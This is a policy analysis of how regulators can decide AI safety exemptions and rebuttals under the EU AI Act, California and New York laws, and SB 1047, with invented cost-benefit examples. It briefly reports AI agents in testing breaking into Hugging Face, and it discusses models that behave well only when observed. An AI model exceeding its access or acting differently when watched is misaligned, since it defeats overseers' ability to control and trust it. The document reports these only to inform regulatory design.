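# Exemptions and Waivers in Frontier AI Safety Regulation: How Regulators Can Decide Them When Developers Know More

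## What an exemption is, and why the developer knows more than the regulator

An exemption is a decision or rule that frees a developer, or one of its models, from a safety requirement that would otherwise apply. Requirements for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best in existence, include testing a model for dangerous capabilities, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have begun to impose such requirements. Because they write rules for models that nobody has built yet, the rules will sometimes apply to a model that does not need them, and its developer may ask for an exemption. The regulator must then decide using evidence that comes mostly from the developer, which benefits if the request is granted.

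### Waivers, rebuttals and rules that never applied

Some exemptions cover a whole class of products without anyone having to apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes one in the EU's July 2026 amendments to its AI Act. Certain duties on AI used as a safety component in regulated products may be reduced where the sector law governing those products already protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems qualify and on what conditions. A waiver, by contrast, is an exemption that a developer (the "applicant") has to apply for. It usually lasts for a limited time and carries conditions.

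A rebuttal is an argument that a model is not risky even though the law presumes that it is. The presumption is usually based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). A developer making a rebuttal admits that its model crossed the threshold but denies that it is dangerous, whereas a developer seeking a waiver may concede the danger and offer to deal with it some other way. Both need to persuade an official, perhaps with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

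Agencies do not use "waiver" and "exemption" uniformly. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its 2017 recommendation, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, reserves "waiver" for cases where Congress expressly gave an agency the power to excuse someone, and "exemption" for cases where that power is only implicit. The distinction matters in American administrative law but is less useful for comparing laws across jurisdictions, where the practical question is whether a developer had to apply and prove something.

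Another distinction that ACUS draws does apply here. Waivers and exemptions excuse a firm in advance, whereas an agency that declines to act after a violation leaves the firm in breach. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models created a similar situation for a year. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers have owed duties on documentation, copyright and training data since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignored its duties during that year had no exemption and was in breach, even though the Commission could not yet fine it.

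Thresholds also differ from exemptions, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave some models free of the duty. If a law covers only models above some amount of compute, or only companies above some revenue, it never covered a small model from a small company. Nobody requested an exemption or weighed evidence about that model, so nobody could have misjudged it, though lawmakers may have set the threshold in the wrong place. Waivers and rebuttals apply only above the threshold, where an official has to assess a particular model and can get it wrong.

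### Why anyone wants exemptions

Regulators have long granted exemptions because a rule written for the usual case fits some cases badly. ACUS also mentions emergencies that make compliance impossible, and firms that would serve the rule's purpose in another way. Frontier AI adds a further difficulty, because lawmakers cannot measure the risk they care about and instead regulate by something they can measure.

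Training compute is the most popular basis for a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and that the companies that run the data centres may be able to confirm it. The same report finds that compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it leaves out how a model spreads through the economy and who uses it, and concludes that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter. A revenue threshold is even less precise because it measures the company, so a large firm's modest model falls under the same duties as its most capable one.

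A first filter based on compute catches very different models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above an estimated 10^25 FLOP. The list included Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Inflection-2, which had used about one forty-sixth as much compute. It also included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, which generate video. Epoch did not judge whether any of these models was dangerous, and a video generator can certainly do harm. But a duty to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons would seem out of place for Sora.

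The filter will catch more models over time, because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 in its cautious scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. Under any of these projections, regulators will have to either supervise a large number of models or raise the threshold.

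Raising the threshold is an alternative to granting exemptions, and often a better one. ACUS advises an agency that keeps approving similar requests to consider revising the regulation. A general revision treats like cases alike and lets the public comment, whereas exemptions for individual firms can look biased, and may be. The case for exemptions also grows with the cost of the required safeguard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves, and points out that where the duty is merely to register a model with the government, covering a harmless one does little damage. Few developers would need a waiver from a duty that light.

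An exemption can also correct a bad proxy only by excusing harmless models that the rule caught. It does nothing about a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. This can happen when a developer trains a model with modest compute and then, as Ansari describes, gets more capability from it by using more computation each time it answers.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose an applicant says its model is harmless, and the regulator does not know whether that is true. The regulator could be uncertain for any of three quite different reasons, and what it should do depends greatly on which one applies.

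The developer is in a position to know things that the regulator does not, and it may know that its model is dangerous and keep quiet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, observes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Even training compute, supposedly an easy number to get, is hard to determine from outside. Epoch AI had to infer it from benchmark scores for many models on its list, and when Epoch checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch thought 22 further models were below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that they were above it. Regulators have even more difficulty with models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators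 cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do.

Private information is what one party knows and another cannot observe. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold such information, the hidden fact about a participant is called its "type". *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this framework with the regulator as the designer of the rules and model providers as the participants. In an exemption request, the private information is whatever the developer knows or believes about its model's risk that the regulator cannot see. A developer misreports when it presents the risk as lower than it believes, whether by lying, leaving something out, or running only the tests that the model will pass.

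Developers have a motive to misreport because they bear the cost of safeguards, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its regulatory proposals on the assumption that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators are short of both expertise and access. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies with banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests. It also explains why inspection powers, the usual remedy, are slow to arrive for AI. Drug inspectors can enter factories and tax authorities can demand accounts because governments first decided what the firms must do. Governments are still working out what to require of AI companies, and therefore what they are entitled to see.

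This shows that AI companies could lie in applications for exemptions and would benefit from doing so, but not that they do lie.

The developer and the regulator may also have the same evidence and honestly interpret it differently, as experts with nothing to gain often do. For example, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about whether compute tracks risk. Some would avoid compute thresholds because they consider compute a poor proxy, while others think the thresholds are viable in combination with closer measures of risk. An exemption application could raise the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a model answers most questions on a virology test correctly. The developer's scientists may see textbook knowledge that any student could look up, while the regulator's scientists may see a model that could patiently tutor someone who should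 not have that help. A penalty for concealment would not resolve this disagreement, because the developer has hidden nothing. In practice, it will be hard to distinguish honest disagreement from misreporting, because a company with a great deal of money at stake may sincerely convince itself that the risk is low, and its application will read just like one from a company that knows better.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the regulator knows how a model will behave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and tests before release often fail to show how it will behave in the real world. The report describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy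 theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the unadjusted models. A developer could honestly disclose all of those benchmark results and the regulator would still not learn about the errors. More disclosure cannot supply information that the developer lacks. Better tests might, and so might waiting, though the report warns that waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed.

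Most real applications will probably mix all three. The developer knows more than the regulator, and quite possibly not enough.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show what is at stake, and they are not estimates of any actual model's risk.

Suppose a rule requires a safeguard that costs the developer $50m. The safeguard averts $10m of expected harm to other people if the model is low-risk and $300m if it is high-risk. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the $300m could represent a one-in-1,000 chance of a $300bn disaster, and the $10m a one-in-30,000 chance of the same disaster. Of the developers that apply for an exemption, 80% have a low-risk model and 20% have a high-risk one. The regulator knows these proportions but cannot tell which kind of model a particular applicant has.

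Exempting a low-risk model saves $50m and lets through $10m of expected harm, so society gains $40m. Exempting a high-risk model also saves $50m, but it lets through $300m of expected harm, and society loses $250m. Refusing leaves the rule in force and changes nothing, which makes it the zero point for everything else. Per 100 applicants, the totals come out like this:

| Policy | 80 low-risk applicants | 20 high-risk applicants | Average per applicant |
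|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt everyone | +$3,200m | −$5,000m | −$18m |
| Refuse everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exempt only the low-risk (perfect information) | +$3,200m | $0 | +$32m |

So a regulator that cannot tell applicants apart does better to refuse them all, even though four in five deserve an exemption. A wrongful grant, which exempts a high-risk model, costs society $250m, while a wrongful refusal, which holds a low-risk model to the rule, forgoes $40m. One wrongful grant wipes out the benefit of a little more than six correct ones.

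How common would low-risk models have to be before exempting everyone made sense? Call their share p. The policy breaks even when the gains balance the losses:

40 × p = 250 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 250/290, or about 86%. The 80% in the example is not far short of that, and the answer shifts a good deal with the harm that one assumes. If a high-risk model threatened only $100m of harm, a wrongful grant would cost $50m and the break-even share would fall to about 56%. At $3bn of harm it would rise to nearly 99%. A regulator that worries mainly about catastrophes will want to be very sure indeed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that AI systems will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

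The same arithmetic shows how an honest disagreement about risk can decide a case. Suppose a developer sincerely puts the chance that its model is low-risk at 95%, and the regulator, working from the same file, puts it at 70%. On the developer's estimate, an exemption is worth $25.5m to society (0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 250). On the regulator's, it costs society $47m. They agree on every dollar figure and neither has hidden anything, but the developer's estimate is above the 86% threshold and the regulator's is below it. If instead both know only that four in five such models are low-risk, they should agree to refuse the exemption, at least until someone learns more.

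In the example, perfect information would raise the average result from zero to $32m per applicant, so society should spend at most $32m per applicant, on average, to learn which models are low-risk. Tests are always imperfect, so they are worth less than this.

The regulator learns very little from the application. In the example, an exemption is worth $50m to the developer whether its model is low-risk or high-risk, because the harm falls entirely on other people. (In reality, a court might make the developer pay for some of the harm, although it remains uncertain how far existing liability law covers AI harms.) Since neither kind of developer loses anything by applying, both apply and both describe their models as safe. After reading an application, the regulator still puts the probability that the model is low-risk at 80%.

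## Exemption routes in frontier AI laws and bills

Few frontier AI laws let a developer argue that its model deserves different treatment. The EU AI Act does, and the European Commission decides. Under other rules, the developer decides for itself and the authorities may check later, or the outcome depends only on a numerical threshold. A developer that knew its model was dangerous could exploit some of these arrangements much more easily than others.

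### The EU rebuttal

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that places the model on the market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can specify how to measure capabilities and impact. Until it does, the Act relies on its presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

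The European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026) sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

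The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply this. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The provider must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so doubtful cases go against the provider. The notification should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises, but does not require, providers to describe details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

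Providers may have to submit their arguments before they have trained the model. Companies allocate computing power before training starts, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total in advance and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The arguments accompany the notification, so a provider's only evidence may be forecasts extrapolated from smaller models. Article 52 does not mention a second opportunity for a provider whose model turns out weaker than it forecast.

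The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission will compare it with the most advanced models at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so a model like Inflection-2 has a better case than one like Grok-3. The same model would also have a better case if it were built two years later, because the most advanced models keep improving.

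A video generator such as Sora is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a text-to-video model may count as general-purpose, so its developer probably could not win an exemption by arguing that the model is too narrow. The developer would have to argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The guidelines do not specify whether to compare it with models of the same kind or with all models. The answer could decide the case, because a leading video generator may well be among the most advanced of its kind but unable to write computer code.

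A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but claim that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this claim. Suppose a model could help someone build a biological weapon but refuses nearly every request to do so. In the Commission's view, the risk remains, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. The refusals help the provider meet that duty but do not remove it. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

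This makes the EU route narrower than it may sound. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a reference guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) write that the Act binds every company above the threshold unless the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, gives it "a waiver". Strictly speaking, the Act offers only a rebuttal, although it leaves providers some freedom in how they comply.

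Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. A provider owes them from the time its model meets the condition, and stops owing them only if the Commission tells it that its arguments have succeeded. In the invented example, the developer would have to keep the $50m safeguard in place while it waited, so it could not delay the duties by filing a rebuttal that was bound to fail. But a low-risk developer would also have to pay for the safeguard while it waited, and Article 52 sets the Commission no deadline. Before it rejects any arguments, the Commission will send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. It will give reasons whichever way it decides.

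After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. The guidelines are unclear about the consequences for a provider that misled the Commission. Under one passage, a rejection makes the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider would have been in breach for the whole period. But in the passage on reversals, the model "becomes" one with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties start only then. On that reading, a dishonest provider would face only the duties it would have had anyway, and would keep whatever it saved in the meantime.

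Article 52 itself attaches no penalty to a false rebuttal, but the Commission has a stronger power elsewhere in the Act. Since August 2026, it has been able to send model providers formal requests for information and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The Commission could perhaps close the gap in Article 52 by asking the provider the important questions again in a formal request while the duties are still in force.

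Article 52 allows reassessment only for models that the Commission placed in the class by its own decision. Their providers may request it six months after the decision if they have "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission maintains its decision, they must wait at least another six months before asking again. A provider that tried and failed to rebut the compute presumption has no such right under Article 52, even if newer models have since far surpassed its own.

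It is not publicly known whether any provider has used the rebuttal route, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its decisions on rebuttals. If a large model is missing from the list, its provider may have made a successful rebuttal or may never have notified the Commission.

Demand for the route will depend on the threshold, which the Commission can change without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision, along with a new rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already has one. In February 2026 the Commission still listed a review of the threshold among its priorities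 but had moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to any change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The July amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Articles 51 and 52. If the threshold stays where it is, the Commission may receive many rebuttals from developers whose models are far from the frontier.

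Developers of open-source models would have an additional reason to file a rebuttal. The Act excuses them from some documentation duties, on conditions that include publishing the model's parameters and not charging for it. This exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. A successful rebuttal would therefore free them from these documentation duties as well as the duties for models with systemic risk.

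### Exits that the developer decides alone

Other routes out of the AI Act's duties require no application. The extra duties apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Developers judge this for themselves, and they seem unlikely to judge wrongly in the Commission's examples, which include models for weather forecasting and chess.

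The research exclusion is more troubling. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that the incident exposed a gap in the Act. The Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and OpenAI's models were still in internal testing, so lawyers can dispute whether any of those duties applied.

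The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap somewhat. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and require notification before training is complete. This helps when a company intends to sell the model in Europe. But a company that keeps a model for its own use can still get something close to an exemption without applying for one, and without any official weighing the risk.

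The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI contains a much smaller exemption, which the developer also grants to itself. The code sets out steps companies can take to comply with the Act. In January 2026 its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, while Meta had declined to sign. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their frontier models, in addition to running their own tests. As Kodama and Chen note, signatories may skip the outside evaluation when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, so the exemption can save a developer several weeks.

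The exemption makes sense because developers release many minor variations on their models and capable outside evaluators are scarce. Having evaluators start again each time a developer trims a model to make it cheaper to run would waste their time. But the developer makes the comparison, and the exemption removes the outsider who would be best placed to dispute it. Even an honest developer could get the comparison wrong, because standard benchmarks can miss new errors, as they did with the language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer.

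The Commission can at least question providers afterwards. Its first formal requests to model providers, in late August 2026, covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq, so a signatory that skips one will probably have to explain why.

Article 6 of the AI Act provides for another self-assessment, which covers AI systems put to particular uses rather than the underlying models. The Act lists uses, such as biometric identification, for which it normally treats a system as "high-risk". (This category is unrelated to the high-risk model in the invented example.) Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with a listed use can conclude, without anyone's permission, that the system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before putting the system on the market,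 register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments kept these requirements and cut two items from the registration form. Without registration, the authorities would not know which providers had exempted themselves, and so could not tell whose assessments to request.

The amendments also narrowed the other route into the high-risk class, which covers AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer count. To stop providers from leaving the class by simply describing their products differently, the legislators added that a system counts as a safety component whenever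 its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, if an AI system controls the doors of a lift and a malfunction could crush a passenger, its maker still has to comply even if it markets the system as a way to shorten queues.

None of this has been tested in practice, because the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for safety components.

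### Thresholds in the American states

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500m. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. SB 53 has no procedure for a developer whose model exceeds the threshold to argue that the model is harmless.

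A developer has less need of an exemption under California's SB 53 than it would in Europe. SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that considers its model harmless can promise fairly little. Once it publishes its promises, it must keep them, and Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for breaking them at $1m per violation. In effect, the developer, when drafting its framework, makes some of the judgements that the Commission would make in a rebuttal. A developer that knows its model is dangerous can also promise little, though the same penalty applies if it makes false statements that the law forbids.

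SB 53 allows developers to meet one of its duties, reporting serious safety incidents, by complying with an equivalent federal rule. According to Baker McKenzie, California's Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as at least substantially similar to the state's own reporting requirements. The developer must then tell the office that it intends to rely on the designated federal rule.

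This route avoids the main difficulty with exemptions because the office compares two sets of rules and does not have to assess any model, so developers gain no advantage from their private information. The office can still make a mistake, but low-risk and high-risk developers would benefit equally from it. The route works only where another rule already serves the same purpose, so it cannot help a developer that thinks its model needs no rule at all.

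New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen find it otherwise very similar to SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 differs in whom it covers. Huxiu reports that developing a model, not only releasing it, can trigger regulation there, and that outside auditors check companies every year. The development trigger would leave less room for the kind of unreleased model that the EU's definition excludes. The SANDBOX Act, a much more open-ended proposal before Congress, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.

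### Two exemptions that never became law

SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, would originally have let developers certify their own exemptions. The 5 June 2024 version of the bill (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations of compute costing over $100m. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, prepare to shut it down and write a detailed safety protocol. A "limited duty exemption" would have lifted most of these duties.

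To claim the exemption, the developer had to have "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked any hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and enabling cyberattacks that did at least $500m of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what other people might do to the model after training. An earlier draft had required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities. The June version softened this to reasonable assurance and added that the term did not mean certainty.

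A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the new model to be no more generally capable than a model that already had an exemption, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it had to train the model under the full set of duties and then test it. Either way, it sent a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The division did not have to approve the exemption.

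The drafters treated developers' errors differently depending on their cause. A developer that lied risked prosecution for perjury. A developer that overlooked a danger could not rely on its exemption if a recognised testing body or another developer of a comparable model had already identified that danger. A developer that made an honest mistake before training faced no penalty if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. These distinctions were thoughtful, because a penalty severe enough for a liar would have frightened an honest developer working from forecasts. But 30 days is a short time to discover what a model can do, and people often find out only after release.

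Courts could also have imposed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100m threshold, a first fine could have reached $10m, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

One wrongful exemption could have led to others. The bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model that did not qualify for an exemption. Developers therefore measured the danger of a new model against what exempt models already made possible. If a company mistakenly exempted a model that gave real help with a weapon, a rival with an equally helpful model could argue that its own model added no danger, because people could already get that help from the exempt one. The definitions were also circular, since a model qualified for an exemption if it had no hazardous capability,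 and whether it had one depended partly on which models qualified for exemptions.

The legislature later dropped the exemption. The bill does not explain why, so the reasons can only be inferred. The wording had already changed from excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance, which suggests that the drafters had trouble finding a standard that a developer could meet before training. The June version also introduced the $100m cost requirement, which automatically excluded cheaper models and left fewer harmless ones that needed an exemption. Newsom still vetoed the bill. Baker McKenzie reports that he thought it too broad and not tailored enough to actual risks, an objection that an exemption for harmless models might have answered. When California legislated again the following year, it required less of developers and did not include the exemption.

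The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drafted a model bill that defined frontier AI broadly so that a proposed federal agency would have authority over anything that might prove dangerous. A fast-track exemption would then cover models that met the definition but were clearly harmless.

The fast track works well for a weather model, but less well for a language model whose developer says it is clearly harmless. To know whether the case was easy, the agency would have to examine the claim properly, and the track would no longer be fast. Otherwise, it would be taking the developer's word. The drafters considered moving to a system of tiers, in which developers in the lower tiers would only have to report to the agency and would not need a licence. Fewer developers would then have a reason to seek an exemption.

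The following table compares the routes that have a detailed legal text.

| Route | Who decides | Burden of proof | Deadline | Consequence of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rebuttal, Article 52(2) | Commission | Developer must "manifestly" call the presumption into question | Developer files within two weeks; none for the Commission | Commission may reverse its acceptance; fines for misleading replies to formal requests |
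| EU reassessment of a designated model, Article 52(5) | Commission | Developer must give new, objective and detailed reasons | At least six months after each decision | Fines for misleading replies to formal requests |
| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | Developer | Developer makes the comparison itself | Before release | Fines for misleading replies to formal requests |
| EU self-assessment, Article 6(3) | Developer | Developer documents its reasons; authorities may ask for them | Before the system goes on the market | Penalties that each member state sets |
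| SB 53, equivalent federal rule | California's Office of Emergency Services | None concerning the model; the office compares the rules | Developer declares its intention before relying on the rule | Up to $1m per violation if it fails to report an incident as required |
| SB 1047, limited duty exemption (never law) | Developer | Developer must have "reasonable assurance" | Before training, or after testing and within 30 days of release | Perjury; fines of up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% |

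## What an applicant should have to prove

A developer that wants an exemption could try to prove any of three things: that its model lacks the dangerous capability that prompted the rule, that some other measure would protect people as well as the required one, or that complying would cost too much. The EU's Article 52 rebuttal allows only the first. American regulators of cars, aircraft and fuel have long considered the other two, and their records show how each works when the applicant supplies most of the evidence.

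### Absence, equivalence and hardship

A developer can easily prove that some capabilities are absent. A weather model, for example, clearly cannot explain how to grow a virus. This is harder to prove for a large language model, because a failed test may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. The regulator therefore needs the test results and an account of how the testers got them, including whether they gave the model tools or trained it further on the subject. With access to the model, the regulator could rerun the tests, but only the developer knows what was in the training data, how earlier versions performed, and which tests it ran but left out of the application.

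To prove that an alternative is as safe as the required safeguard, a developer has to show how much protection each would give. The regulator may know something about the required safeguard from other companies. But the protection the alternative gives usually depends on the developer's own systems and practices, such as how its staff handle the files that contain the model.

A big advantage of requiring equal safety, though, is that the regulator does not need to know how risky the model is. Suppose that, in the invented example, the developer offers a $10m measure that averts exactly as much harm as the required $50m safeguard. Society saves $40m whether the model is low-risk or high-risk. Even a slightly less effective measure can be worth accepting. For a high-risk model, where the safeguard averts $300m of harm, society still gains from the swap if the alternative averts at least 87%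 of that. The regulator must still judge the measure, but the measure may be easier to inspect than the model.

To prove hardship, an applicant would instead submit accounts, price quotations and forecasts of lost business. An auditor can check the accounts, but the forecasts are the applicant's own. Because the safeguard in the example costs both kinds of developer $50m, the regulator could learn nothing about the model's risk even from perfect proof of the cost.

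The safeguard's cost affects whether an exemption is worthwhile. The safeguard averts an average of $68m of harm per applicant (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 300), so if it cost more than that, society would do better to exempt everyone. A developer that could inflate its cost estimate from $50m to $70m would therefore win an exemption without providing any evidence about its model.

### A short safety case

A safety case makes the developer set out each step between its evidence and its conclusion, so the regulator can identify any step it doubts. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that they keep each kind of risk below a threshold the regulator sets. Its illustrative threshold for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The paper does not specify whether this means per year or per model, and a regulator would have to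 decide that before anyone could check whether a developer meets the threshold.

A fixed threshold can rule out an exemption that weighing costs and benefits would support. In the invented example, the low-risk model could carry a one-in-30,000 chance of disaster without its safeguard. It would fail the illustrative threshold, even though society would gain $40m by exempting it.

Here is a short safety case for an exemption, again invented. A law requires developers to protect large models against theft by well-funded criminals. A developer has trained a language model slightly above the compute threshold and asks to use ordinary commercial security. It claims that a thief who stole the model would be no closer to making a biological weapon than someone using a model that anyone can already download. That claim depends on four others:

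| Step in the argument | Evidence | What only the developer knows | What would void the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is no better at the relevant laboratory work than the downloadable one | Both models' results on the same tests; a trial in which novices plan experiments with each | Little, if the regulator can rerun the tests | New tests show that it is better |
| A thief could not improve it much | Results after the developer's staff trained it on biology and gave it tools | How hard the staff tried | Someone finds a cheap way to improve it |
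| The developer has reported every relevant test | A complete log, signed by a senior officer | Whether the log is complete | An unreported result comes to light |
| The model in use is the one that the staff tested | A digital fingerprint of the model; records of later training | Whether the records are accurate | The developer trains it further |

The argument needs all four steps. If the regulator is 95% sure of each, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 81% sure that the whole argument holds. It can be more confident that the model is harmless, because a harmless model may have a flawed safety case. The first step also has the same weakness as SB 1047's definition of hazardous capability, since one dangerous model on the internet would make it easier to exempt the next.

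The developer chose these four steps and may have missed a step that matters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how an American drug company released a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. A regulator can guard against such omissions by publishing, before anyone applies, the claims that every safety case must cover, or by hiring someone to write an opposing "risk case".

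Most of the evidence in the table concerns how the model behaves when tested, which Wasil and colleagues call behavioural evidence. They also want evidence about what happens inside the model, because a model might behave well only when it appears to be observed. A developer that claims it can detect this might have to prove it by examining a set of models that give identical answers and picking out the ones its examiners have secretly trained to misbehave when nobody is watching. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on model internals that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

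### Cars and equal safety

American car makers have been able to apply for exemptions from safety standards since 1968. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* lists four grounds: hardship, a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, and overall safety at least equal to that of a nonexempt vehicle. Whichever ground the applicant chooses, the exemption must also be in the public interest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides the applications under implementing regulations known as Part 555.

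The hardship ground does not require a manufacturer to prove equal safety. Congress limited it to manufacturers that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the most recent year and had tried in good faith to comply. A manufacturer of any size can apply on the other grounds, but the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12 months. A hardship exemption lasts up to three years and the others up to two.

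These limits keep mistakes small, because a few thousand faulty cars can hurt only a limited number of people. Neither limit would do the same for AI, because a small company's model can reach millions of users within days, and capping the number of users would not help much if one of them could start an epidemic with the model's help.

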